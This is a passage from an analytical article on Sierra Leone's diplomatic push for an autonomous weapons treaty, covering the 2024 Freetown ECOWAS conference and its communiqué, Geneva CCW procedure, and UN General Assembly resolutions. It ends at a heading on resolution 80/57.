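# Sierra Leone's Freetown conference and its push for an autonomous weapons treaty

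## The treaty debate and how Sierra Leone entered it

An autonomous weapons system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and a majority of them now favour a treaty. Sierra Leone, in West Africa, became one of the more active of these states in 2021. In April 2024 it hosted the first African regional conference on the subject in its capital, Freetown, where West African states issued a communiqué supporting a treaty. It has also sponsored resolutions in the UN General Assembly and worked through African groupings and the Geneva talks, which were due to reach a review conference in November 2026.

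### What a treaty would cover

Diplomats in these talks usually speak of a "legally binding instrument". The term covers a free-standing treaty or a protocol attached to an existing one, but not a political declaration, which a state can abandon without breaking the law. Most supporters want a two-tier approach, with a ban on some autonomous weapons and rules for the rest. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, proposes in *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) to ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and to limit where and for how long armed forces may use the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise wants states to prohibit certain types and strictly regulate all others.

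A drone that carries a facial-recognition profile and kills whoever matches it would fall under the ban, because it targets a person and no human confirms the match. A warship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, such as the American Phalanx, would probably fall under the rules instead, because it attacks objects at short range and the crew can switch it off. A treaty might still require the crew to supervise the gun and keep it out of automatic mode near civilian aircraft.

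The border between the tiers depends on meaningful human control, the degree of human judgement over the use of force that treaty supporters want the law to require. States disagree about exactly what this involves. Sierra Leone and nine other delegations offered one account in a working paper, the United Nations' *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). They divided the concept into human judgement in deciding to use the weapon and human intervention, the operator's ability to supervise, redirect and call off the weapon. They also proposed a stricter test, under which a system that uses lethal force falls outside meaningful human control if it has not identified its targets before activation. It is unclear how many systems would fail this test, since many defensive weapons cannot identify their target until it appears.

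All sides in the Geneva talks accept that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons, but they disagree over whether that law is sufficient. *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Bruun's survey of the 2021 talks for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, records France, Japan, Russia and the United States as arguing that humanitarian law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines could improve compliance. Austria, Brazil and others replied that the law requires value judgements that no one can delegate to a machine. Most delegations wanted "human control" as the standard, but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that kept the term out of the agreed language. Delegations also disagreed over the word "lethal", which usually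 precedes "autonomous weapons systems" in UN texts. India, Israel and Russia insisted on it, while most others pointed out that a weapon can break the law without killing anyone.

By August 2024 the Future of Life Institute had counted 119 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument, 10 against and 59 undeclared. These totals slightly overstate the supporters' strength, because the 119 include China, which backs negotiations only "if and when conditions are ripe", and the ten opponents include Russia, the United States, India and Israel, all of which develop such weapons.

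### Two routes through the United Nations

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework agreement to which states add protocols on particular weapons. For a protocol on autonomous weapons, the parties first give a mandate to a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to every party despite its name. They do this at their annual meeting or at a review conference held about every five years. The Group discusses proposals, drafts possible elements of an instrument and adopts a report. The parties then decide whether to open negotiations, and the negotiators have to agree on a text. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. In March 2025, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 128 parties to the convention and 111 to its protocol on blinding lasers.

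At each of these stages the parties decide by consensus, which a UN legal opinion quoted in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) defines as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". A single objection can block a decision, even if it doesn't concern the substance. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda of a five-day session, ostensibly because sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine kept its representatives from travelling to Geneva. The delegations spent two days on procedure and the other three in closed informal meetings.

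All 193 UN members can take part in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. A group of states writes a draft resolution, and others may co-sponsor it by formally adding their names. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on the draft before the full Assembly does. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, by majority vote in December 2023. Such resolutions are recommendations and do not oblige any state to give up a weapon. However, the Assembly can vote to convene a conference that negotiates a treaty under its own rules and makes decisions by majority, as it did for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Any resulting treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

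That precedent also shows the weakness of the route, since no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty. Supporters answer that a treaty can shape the conduct of states outside it. Human Rights Watch (2021) cited the United States, which never joined the 2008 ban on cluster munitions but had used them in only one strike since the ban was adopted. This is a fair point about American use up to then, but the United States supplied cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Negotiating outside the CCW would therefore avoid a text that is almost certain to be blocked, but risk a treaty that the main producers ignore.

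Neither route came with a deadline. In July 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed one in a policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, calling on states to conclude a binding two-tier instrument by 2026. On 5 October 2023 he and Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly appealed for the same thing. Lansana Gberie, Sierra Leone's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, fully supported the appeal in an interview, *Unregulated Autonomous Weapons Systems Pose Risk to Africa* (Ighobor, 2024). However, a Secretary-General cannot open treaty negotiations, and the 2026 date did not bind any government.

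### What the routes cost a small state

Consensus gives a small state the same power to object as Russia, but Ishmael Bhila's *Strained missions* (2024) found that it suits small states less well in practice. Between May and December 2023 Bhila, a researcher at Paderborn University in Germany, interviewed ten diplomats from small states of the global South: four African, three Asian, two Latin American and one Middle Eastern. Each was the only person at their Geneva mission who dealt with disarmament. Bhila also observed sessions of the Group of Governmental Experts from 2022 and reviewed recordings going back to 2017. The states are anonymous, so it is unclear whether Sierra Leone was one of them. The interviews leave out governments with no mission in Geneva, which are the worst placed to take part.

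Above all, the interviewees described a shortage of people. One said that colleagues from larger states came with eight experts, while capitals half a day's flight away could not spare one. A delegate from an arms-producing country asked another interviewee, who was reading the Group's whole report alone, which paragraph they were responsible for. Most small states in the global South also have no national policy on emerging technologies to guide their delegates, who have to master the subject and then persuade their capitals that it matters. The phrase "bread and butter" came up in three interviews to describe the issues that take priority, such as debt and insurgency. Some interviewees said their governments stayed silent on autonomous weapons in exchange for support in trade and development talks.

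Small states find it hard to use a veto under these conditions. Bhila argues that Russia and the United States can block a report with few political consequences, whereas a small-state diplomat who takes a quick position without instructions runs a serious risk. Voting in the Assembly takes far less staff time, but small states may end up voting on texts they had no part in writing, and Bhila thinks alignment with a big power counts for more there than expertise does. Ten interviews are too few to show how widely any of this applies, but the staffing problem came up in all of them.

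Four of the fifteen states that belonged to the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) at the time of the Freetown conference are not on UNODA's list of parties to the CCW. Gambia, Ghana and Guinea are outside the convention, and Nigeria signed it in 1982 but has not ratified it. All fifteen, however, have a vote in the General Assembly.

### Sierra Leone's record before 2024

Sierra Leone has been a party to the CCW for two decades. It deposited its ratification on 30 September 2004, according to the United Nations' *Draft Report* (2004) of that year's meeting of the parties, and the convention took effect for it six months later. By that November, only Lithuania, Sweden and Sierra Leone had accepted the newest protocol, on explosive remnants of war. Sierra Leone accepted it because unexploded ordnance from its civil war still threatened rural communities, as the Government of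 Sierra Leone (2004) told a landmine conference in Nairobi.

Sierra Leone's part in the autonomous weapons debate becomes visible in 2021, when it joined Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines and Uruguay in a written contribution to the Geneva talks. Bhila dates this alliance to 2020, names Costa Rica, Panama and the Philippines as founders, and says Sierra Leone joined later, while Bruun counts Sierra Leone among six original members in 2021. *CSKR Statement to the informal discussions* (2021), by Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty, supports Bruun on the first joint paper. It names all six states and commends them for recommending a ban on systems that target human beings.

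The alliance grew quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) lists eight states speaking together on 3 August, after El Salvador and Palestine had joined, and nine, now including Argentina, on 5 August. Ecuador joined before the session closed on 13 August, making it the "Group of 10". Guatemala, Kazakhstan and Nigeria brought the total to thirteen by the end of the year.

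The Group of 10 asked for a new CCW protocol. According to Human Rights Watch's summary, the protocol would prohibit fully autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons directed at people, and those that lack sufficient predictability, reliability, oversight or explainability. Soldiers may signal surrender through body language that varies with culture, and the group argued that biometric markers would miss what a human being understands from experience. It also warned that programmers would carry their own biases into the targeting software.

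Stop Killer Robots' *Momentum towards a new legal framework* (2021) reports that Sierra Leone also made its own statement in August 2021, calling for a binding framework and for states to carry out Resolution 473 of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The resolution, which the African Union body had passed that March, calls for meaningful human control over machine autonomy in selecting human targets. In December, when the alliance had eleven members, Sierra Leone delivered the alliance's joint statements on two successive days, and other members took turns speaking for the group. For missions with one disarmament diplomat each, sharing the work was probably as valuable as the added political weight.

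None of it changed the consensus. The CCW's review conference that month gave the Group of Governmental Experts a mandate only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Sierra Leone and its partners responded in 2022 by writing the treaty they wanted. In the *Roadmap* they asked the Group to recommend that its next mandate be to negotiate. Sierra Leone also signed a broader United Nations *Working paper* (2022) with 22 other delegations, among them Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Switzerland, and co-sponsored a full draft treaty, the United Nations' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022). It appears on every version of the sponsors' list, which grew from eight states when the July session opened (Acheson, 2022, *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*) to eleven in the UN document of 9 August. Nigeria is also listed, although it has never ratified the convention to which the protocol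 would have been added.

The draft has seven short articles. Parties would have to keep meaningful human control over any weapon with autonomous functions throughout its life cycle, avoid data sets that amplify racial or gender bias, review new weapons for legality and report every year on their compliance, but the draft does not provide for inspections. The prohibition is narrower than the group's 2021 position. It applies to autonomous weapons that are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control "and" whose use does not comply with humanitarian law or the dictates of public conscience. Read literally, this wording bans only weapons that fail both tests. The draft also drops the separate ban on weapons that target people. The sponsors may have done this to attract support, but the text contains no explanation.

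The Group of Governmental Experts did not take up the draft. Reaching Critical Will's *No meaningful progress at the UN Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) described the group's final report for 2022 as "stripped of its substantive content". The report recommended the same mandate for another year. Bhila argues that the draft at least obliged the big powers to start writing their own contributions as draft articles, and quotes one diplomat who called such articles "the American way of extending their hand". Bhila's study does not establish that the draft caused this change, and the United States continued to oppose a treaty.

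Treaty supporters then began to organise by region. Costa Rica hosted a Latin American and Caribbean conference in February 2023, Caribbean states adopted a declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September, and the Philippines held an Indo-Pacific meeting in December. West Africa had not held a comparable meeting. Sierra Leone entered 2024 with more standing than usual to convene one, because it had just taken up an elected two-year seat on the UN Security Council and was also a member of the African Union's Peace and Security Council. Neither body negotiates weapons treaties, but when Ighobor asked why Sierra Leone was leading on the issue, Gberie, the chief organiser of the Freetown conference, cited both seats first. He then mentioned President Julius Maada Bio's service as a young officer among the first peacekeepers in Liberia's civil war.

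## The Freetown conference and what its communiqué commits states to

Sierra Leone's government announced the conference in early March 2024, six weeks before it opened on 17 April. Fullah (2024), in *S/L Hosts ECOWAS Conference on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reported that the country's permanent mission in Geneva initiated the event, and Bio later said the mission had "spearheaded" the preparations with the foreign ministry's support and thanked it. According to the announcement, carried in Owl Press' *Sierra Leone to Host ECOWAS Conference on Autonomous Weapons* (2024), the government wanted to encourage ECOWAS members to give priority to human control and to "build momentum towards a common position". By the opening day, the foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, went further and urged delegates to build a regional policy that they could present to the international community, according to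 This Day's *Sierra Leone hosts first regional conference on autonomous weapons* (2024).

### Preparation and funding

In the first week of April, Gberie briefed the ambassadors of ECOWAS states in Geneva and asked for their political and technical guidance. Costa Rica's ambassador, Christian Guillermet Fernandez, told them about the regional conference his country had held a year earlier. The Permanent Mission of Sierra Leone in Geneva's *Sierra Leone Embassy in Switzerland Hosts Ambassadors In Prep For Regional Conference* (2024) said the Freetown meeting would adopt a "strong outcome document" by consensus. Delegations therefore knew two weeks in advance that there would be a text, and because adoption required consensus, any of them could hold out for weaker wording, much as they could in the Geneva talks.

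The local partner was the Centre for Accountability and Rule of Law, a civil society organisation in Freetown that helped the foreign ministry organise the event. It is unclear who paid. Fullah's report says that "funding has been secured" but names no donor. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes the conference as "supported by Stop Killer Robots", which could mean money, staff time or help finding speakers. The campaign also made small grants for work in Sierra Leone that year, but the grant rounds in the report began in June, after the conference. Campaigners commonly help with such meetings, and Stop Killer Robots was openly a partner in the Caribbean conference.

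### Who attended

According to the foreign ministry's account in This Day, "ECOWAS Foreign Ministers" attended, along with security experts and artificial intelligence specialists. Conteh (2024), in *As it Ends 2-Day Conference in Freetown… ECOWAS Adopts Communiqué*, identifies only two foreign ministers among the speakers, Kabba and Mamadou Tangara of The Gambia. The other speakers included Abdel-Fatau Musah, the ECOWAS commissioner for political affairs, peace and security; Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who sent a video message; and a representative of the African Union. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for a treaty, explained the two-tier approach on an expert panel.

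Neither the communiqué nor these accounts list the states that took part. This matters most for Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, whose military governments had announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS. According to UNOWAS, the UN's office for West Africa and the Sahel, they formally withdrew on 29 January 2025, so they were still members when the conference met in April 2024. Armed groups are especially strong in these three countries, and the conference was largely about such groups, so the three states' absence would have weakened it. The organisers issued the communiqué in English, French and Portuguese, the official languages of ECOWAS, which shows whom they wanted to reach but not who attended.

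Gberie told Ighobor that some ECOWAS members were outside the CCW or had not followed the global discussions, and that the conference brought them into the debate. Tangara's speech supports this for The Gambia, which is not a party to the convention. It is unclear whether Ghana and Guinea, which are also not parties, sent anyone.

### The case Sierra Leone made

Bio's *Keynote Address* (2024) focused on what autonomous weapons might do within West Africa. He argued that because these weapons are easy to copy and pass on, insurgents, terrorists and criminals could acquire them and use them against governments in "already fragile societies". This is plausible, since much of what makes such a weapon autonomous is software, and the rest of the weapon may be a cheap commercial drone. However, a treaty would not bind armed groups directly. It could require states to control exports and guard their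 stocks, which would help keep armies' weapons from reaching these groups but would do much less to stop a group from building its own from commercial parts.

Bio also warned of an arms race that would destabilise whole regions. Gberie developed this point in his June interview, saying that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for going to war because military powers, which dislike taking casualties, could inflict losses without suffering any. He also mentioned the risk of "flash wars", in which automated systems escalate a clash before anyone can stop it, and said an arms race would divert money from peacebuilding and development. Whereas Bio spoke mainly about armed groups, Gberie was at least as worried about "highly militarized countries" using these weapons with impunity. He said ECOWAS states hoped a treaty would keep the most militarised countries from becoming more dominant.

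Both men argued that autonomous weapons would make it harder to hold anyone accountable for unlawful killing. Gberie said responsibility for the atomic bombings of the Second World War was easy to assign because people carefully selected the targets, whereas no such person exists when a weapon selects its own. The example only weakly supports his point, because nobody stood trial for those bombings. Someone also has to activate an autonomous weapon, and existing law may well hold a commander responsible for sending one into a crowded town. Responsibility is harder to assign when the weapon does something that neither its commander nor its programmers intended or could reasonably have foreseen.

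The civil war of 1991–2002 gave Sierra Leone particular standing to speak about weapons. Bio said that his country understood the "devastating impact of armed conflict" and had worked to rebuild, but he drew no specific lesson about weapons law from the war. The communiqué comes closer, attributing part of the region's violence to inadequate international regulation of the arms trade. States adopted the Arms Trade Treaty only in 2013, after the weapons that fuelled West Africa's wars had spread, and Sierra Leone wanted rules on autonomous weapons to come earlier.

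Bio took care not to sound hostile to technology, citing his government's Directorate of Science, Technology and Innovation. He also wanted West African states to help shape global norms instead of being "mere recipients, targets or beneficiaries of them". allAfrica reported Musah's view that similar weapons were already attacking from the air without human control, and that West African leaders should adopt regulations to avoid encouraging their use in the region.

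### A treaty without the military powers

Gberie acknowledged in the interview that people often call a treaty useless if the countries using autonomous weapons do not sign it. He argued that "with international law, accountability can be determined, whether states are parties or not", and that this carried moral and practical weight.

This statement overstates the reach of treaties. A treaty's rules can come to bind states outside it as customary law, but only if states generally follow them out of a sense of legal obligation, which usually takes years. A state that has objected consistently from the start can generally stay exempt, and Russia, the United States, India and Israel are already objecting. Gberie is right that soldiers from such countries do not escape the law altogether. Even without a treaty on autonomous weapons, the International Criminal Court, for example, can already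 try a foreign soldier for deliberately attacking civilians on a member state's territory, even if the soldier's own country has never joined the court.

The reply also fits poorly with what Gberie had told journalists in Freetown. *Bio commits to addressing autonomous weapons challenges* (Kamara, 2024) reports him arguing that there would be no accountability for the use of autonomous weapons without a binding instrument. If accountability depends on the treaty, it is hard to see how countries that refuse to join would be held accountable. The two statements are compatible if Gberie meant political accountability, with other governments using the treaty as a standard to judge a non-member's conduct. This is the argument from cluster munitions again, and the American transfers to Ukraine weaken it here too.

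A treaty without the military powers would do more about the threat Bio described, because West African states and their suppliers could agree to restrict transfers into the region even if the United States stayed out. Its effect would depend on which suppliers joined, and Russia, one of Africa's largest sources of arms, probably would not. Gberie also answered that most countries support a treaty and should not let powerful opponents discourage them. That is a good reason to start negotiations, but the resulting treaty might not restrain the countries he was most worried about.

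### The preamble of the communiqué

The representatives adopted ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024) on 18 April. It has a long preamble and four commitments. In the preamble, the representatives accept that new technologies can support economic growth if states develop and share them equitably. They warn that such technologies may otherwise deepen inequality and foster "digital dehumanization", the campaigners' term for treating people as data for machines to process.

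The communiqué's security concerns closely match those in Bio's speech. The representatives expect autonomous weapons to become easy to replicate and trade, including among terrorists and transnational criminal networks. They say proliferation would undermine efforts to build peace through economic and political integration, which is the main purpose of ECOWAS. They conclude that existing law needs "new legally binding rules", with prohibitions and regulations. Austria and Brazil share this position, while some other states consider humanitarian law sufficient.

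In the preamble, the representatives "note" the Belén Communiqué from the 2023 conference in Costa Rica, the declaration that the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted later that year, the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, and the Secretary-General's call for a treaty. In UN usage, noting a text implies neither approval nor disapproval. The representatives repeat the Secretary-General's proposal to ban weapons that function without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and to regulate the rest. They leave out his 2026 deadline, although Bio had cited it on the opening day.

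The representatives in Freetown "recall" two African texts, which suggests a closer connection. One is Resolution 473 of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The other is a 2021 statement in which the African Group, the continent's states acting together, asked the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva for a binding instrument. The communiqué says this instrument was to contain prohibitions and regulations "to ensure meaningful human control". The representatives repeat this aim as background but do not include it in their commitments.

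### The four commitments

In the first and most important commitment, the representatives undertake to support "the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons systems. The instrument is to contain "specific prohibitions and regulations" and to accord with humanitarian law, human rights law and ethical principles. This wording rules out a political declaration as a substitute and adopts the two-tier structure that Moyes had presented. However, because the commitment is only to "support" negotiation, a state could reasonably claim to have met it by making a favourable statement or voting for a resolution, without proposing negotiations, taking part in them or ratifying the result.

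The first commitment also leaves the content of both tiers open. The phrase "meaningful human control" appears three times in the preamble but never in the commitments. The representatives do not define an autonomous weapons system, identify any weapon that the treaty should ban, or set a date or forum for the negotiations. A government could therefore endorse the text and still argue for a ban so narrow that it affected no existing weapon. Gberie later told Ighobor that the communiqué supported an instrument "to prohibit autonomous weapons without meaningful human control". This is a reasonable inference from the preamble, but more specific than the commitment.

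The second commitment is to strengthen regional cooperation and advance "common positions" that contribute to the global effort for a treaty. The third is to promote dialogue with international organisations, civil society and academics. Both describe continuing work, so it would be hard to tell when a state had failed to do it. The communiqué sets no date for another meeting, assigns no office to follow up and includes no request for governments to report on what they have done.

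The fourth commitment is unclear about whether a common regional position already exists. The representatives endorse "the process of working towards the emergence of a common regional position", which implies that there isn't one yet, but they then refer to the position "as articulated in the communiqué" and pledge to work together on "its implementation". The confusion may reflect the difference between the modest aim that the government announced in March and the regional policy that Kabba wanted. The position itself amounts to support for a treaty, without specifying what the treaty should contain.

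At the close of the conference, deputy foreign minister Francess Piagie Alghali described the communiqué as detailing ECOWAS's position on the use of autonomous weapons in the sub-region, according to Conteh's report. But none of the four commitments concerns their use, so a West African army could buy and deploy an autonomous drone without breaching any of them. The commitments also omit the regional regulations that Musah recommended and the African Union representative's proposal to bring autonomous weapons under the ECOWAS Convention.

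Some of this vagueness was probably needed to reach agreement among governments that had mostly not worked on the subject before. The communiqué was still probably enough for Sierra Leone's immediate aim of getting West African states to publicly support a treaty before a much larger conference in Vienna at the end of April. A government that later voted against negotiations would have to explain why it had changed its mind.

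### Whose commitments they are

The communiqué is a statement by representatives of ECOWAS member states, not a formal decision of ECOWAS. It begins "We, representatives of ECOWAS Member States". The bloc takes its formal decisions through the Authority of Heads of State and Government and the Council of Ministers, not through a conference hosted by one member. Musah's participation shows only that the ECOWAS Commission, the bloc's executive, approved of the meeting. Several accounts nevertheless attribute the communiqué to ECOWAS as an organisation. Reaching Critical Will's *ECOWAS member states call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) reported that ECOWAS "adopted" it, as did Conteh's headline.

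The communiqué gained some official standing after the conference, when it was submitted for the Secretary-General's report on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) lists it under "ECOWAS", alongside a submission from the European Union. A submission puts the text on the UN record without requiring a vote by the heads of state. The representatives did not ask the Authority or the Council to endorse the communiqué, and it is unclear whether either has done so since.

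An endorsement by the Authority would have given the ECOWAS Commission a basis for coordinating members' votes and statements. It would also have bound successive governments politically, which the word of unnamed representatives does not, and clarified the position of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger. The communiqué does not show whether these three states ever accepted its commitments, and if they did, leaving ECOWAS might have ended them.

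### How the text compares with Belén and CARICOM

The Freetown conference was the latest of five regional meetings that Human Rights Watch (2024) counted over 14 months. The Belén Communiqué is the closer of the two obvious models its organisers had. Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* quotes the states there as agreeing to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. The first Freetown commitment is nearly the same, but it is to support negotiations, which is somewhat less active than promoting them together. Guillermet Fernandez, who spoke at Gberie's briefing in Geneva, had presented the Belén text as Costa Rica's vice-minister for foreign affairs. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) had suggested that other regions could use it as a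 model.

The Belén communiqué is also easier to attribute to particular governments. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) names 29 participating states from the region, although it puts the number of states behind the communiqué at 33. Like the West African states, they set no timetable, but they described meaningful human control as "paramount" and recognised the need to address autonomous weapons in "other multilateral fora" as well as the CCW.

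The Caribbean states were considerably more specific. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023), they committed to work for a treaty that would ban unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons capable of using force without meaningful human control. It would also ban weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons" and regulate other autonomous weapons. In 2021, Sierra Leone had sought a ban on weapons that target people, so the Freetown text is less specific than both the Caribbean declaration and the host's own earlier position. CARICOM's agency for crime and security hosted the Caribbean conference (CARICOM, 2023), whereas Sierra Leone's government hosted the one in Freetown.

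The Caribbean declaration encourages states to take up autonomous weapons in the General Assembly. Many of the states behind it are outside the CCW. Some ECOWAS members are too, so they had the same reason to name the Assembly. ECOWAS representatives heard conflicting advice. Nakamitsu urged them to take an active part in the Group of Governmental Experts, while Article 36's *Sierra Leone Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect* argued that certain states would keep blocking negotiations there and that the Assembly offered a way around them. The representatives did not choose between the two, so a government can honour the Freetown communiqué while insisting that negotiations take place only in the CCW.

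## Sponsoring resolutions at the UN General Assembly

Sierra Leone has co-sponsored all four texts on autonomous weapons that the General Assembly's First Committee has passed since 2023. No other African state has sponsored more than two. Sponsorship takes little work for a small mission, since it can put its name to a draft that another government has written. The texts went from requesting a report in 2023 to calling for negotiations in Geneva in 2026, but none of them opens treaty negotiations in the Assembly itself.

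### Resolution 78/241 and the missing vote

In the first resolution, 78/241, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons. It asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry for a report the following year. Austria led the work and submitted the draft in October 2023. Shortly before that, Stop Killer Robots' *UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems Gives States Historic Opportunity to #VoteAgainstTheMachine* (2023) named ten states that had already agreed to co-sponsor it, and Sierra Leone was the only African one. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) lists 27 original sponsors, including Cabo Verde, and 16 who joined later, none of whom were African. The total of 43 matches the count in Human Rights Watch (2024), which gives Austria and 42 co-sponsors.

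Bio has claimed that Sierra Leone played a "pivotal role" in drafting this resolution. The claim may be true, but it rests on his word, since nothing in the public record identifies a passage that Sierra Leone wrote. The sponsor lists show only that Sierra Leone was among the first ten states to join the resolution, which Austria submitted. By joining that early, its diplomats probably had a chance to comment on the wording, and they could recommend the text to other African governments.

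The First Committee passed the draft on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Sierra Leone voted in favour, according to the UN General Assembly (2023) record of the meeting. Russia voted against, arguing that the sponsors wanted to take the subject away from the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva. The United States voted in favour, but its delegate rejected "the creation of a parallel process" and thought it too early to negotiate a treaty. South Africa supported the resolution as a whole but abstained on the paragraph requesting the report, because it expected the report to be expensive and thought the CCW's parties had already made their views clear.

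The full Assembly voted on the First Committee's texts on 4 and 22 December 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee list of draft proposals for the 78th session* (2023). It adopted resolution 78/241 on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Twenty-six members did not vote, and the UN General Assembly's country-by-country record lists Sierra Leone among them.

The UN General Assembly (2023) verbatim record does not list Sierra Leone in any vote on the resolution, including the separate votes on eleven paragraphs. Sierra Leone is also missing from the final vote on the previous resolution, 78/240, so its absence was not specific to autonomous weapons. A delegation that misses a vote can tell the UN Secretariat afterwards how it meant to vote, as Timor-Leste did that day, but the record contains no such notice from Sierra Leone. The reason for its absence is unknown.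 The missing vote did not affect the result, but it is a little awkward for a government that claims a pivotal role.

The Secretary-General published the report, A/79/88, in August 2024. It reflected 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and another 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Some submissions included complaints that the Group of Governmental Experts had neglected ethical questions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The Secretary-General received Sierra Leone's position at least through the Freetown communiqué, but it is unclear whether the government also sent written views in its own name.

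### How resolution 79/62 became narrower

Austria and its partners submitted the second draft resolution on 18 October 2024, six months after the Freetown conference. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) lists 16 original sponsors, of which Sierra Leone was the only African state. Twelve more states, including Malawi, joined later, bringing the total to 28, well below the previous year's 43. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Cabo Verde had dropped out, and Cabo Verde's withdrawal left Sierra Leone as the only sponsor from ECOWAS.

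West African governments can sponsor disarmament resolutions as a bloc. In 2023 Nigeria submitted a draft on the illicit trade in small arms on behalf of all ECOWAS members, and the First Committee adopted it without a vote. The Freetown communiqué, which pledged to advance common positions, would have been a good basis for doing the same on autonomous weapons, but the sponsor lists for 2024 and 2025 show that they did not.

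In the preamble to resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the UN General Assembly acknowledges "the important contribution" of several conferences, including the one in Freetown. The resolution does not mention the Freetown communiqué. In the same paragraph, the Assembly acknowledges a summit on military AI in South Korea, whose government wanted the Group of Governmental Experts to remain the central forum and opposed setting deadlines. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain Inform* reports that the Assembly voted separately on whether to keep this paragraph. But it did the same for 19 of the resolution's 28 paragraphs, so the separate vote is not a sign of hostility to Freetown.

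The preamble also notes the Secretary-General's repeated calls "to urgently conclude negotiations" on a binding two-tier instrument, but the Assembly does not make that call itself. In the operative paragraphs, it asks the Group of Governmental Experts to complete its existing mandate, preferably by the end of 2025, and encourages states outside the CCW to join the convention or attend the Group's meetings as observers.

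The main new step was to hold two days of "open informal consultations" in New York in 2025 on the Secretary-General's report. Delegations would exchange views rather than negotiate a text, and the Assembly did not ask for a draft or a recommendation. It also required the consultations to support the Group's mandate, which made it harder to use them to start a rival process. All UN members could attend, including the four ECOWAS states outside the CCW. The preamble stresses the need to support developing countries' participation, but the operative paragraphs provide no money for their travel or staff.

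Human Rights Watch attributes the lack of a negotiating mandate to vigorous opposition from "a small number of states, notably the United States". Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) similarly reports that changes demanded by a few highly militarised states significantly reduced the text's scope. The two accounts are not independent, because Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, but they are consistent with what the American delegate had said about a parallel process a year earlier.

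The United States could not have vetoed a stronger resolution, and with well over 100 governments in favour of a treaty, the sponsors could probably have won a vote on a negotiating mandate. They must therefore have chosen to give way, presumably to keep the support of major arms producers and avoid giving them a reason to abandon the Geneva talks. In the short term this worked fairly well. The First Committee passed the draft on 5 November by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it on 2 December by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly's voting record shows Britain, France and the United States in favour and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. India moved from opposition to abstention, while six eastern European states, including Poland and Ukraine, moved from support to abstention.

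This compromise required a concession from Sierra Leone. In April it had persuaded its neighbours to support "urgent negotiation", but the text it sponsored in October did not call for any negotiations.

### The New York consultations of May 2025

The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, spoke in the high-level opening, which also included video messages from Guterres and the president of the ICRC. He is the only government minister identified in UNODA's list of opening statements. Sierra Leone had not drafted the resolution, so his prominent place suggests that the organisers saw the country as a leading advocate of a treaty.

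Sierra Leone, Nigeria and Costa Rica also worked with the Future of Life Institute to invite delegates to a reception at Nigeria House on the first evening. The reception was an easy way for Sierra Leone to appear alongside West Africa's most populous country and the host of the Belén conference, though it did not commit anyone to a position.

Over the two days, delegations discussed the legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical aspects of autonomous weapons. Costa Rica gave the briefing in the session on regional conferences. UNODA lists no statement by Sierra Leone after the opening, although its list may be incomplete.

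The meeting did not produce a negotiated text. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) puts attendance at 96 states, about half the UN's membership. The meeting gave governments outside the CCW a chance to speak, but many states did not take it, and the Assembly did not order a second round of consultations.

### Resolution 80/57 and draft L.37

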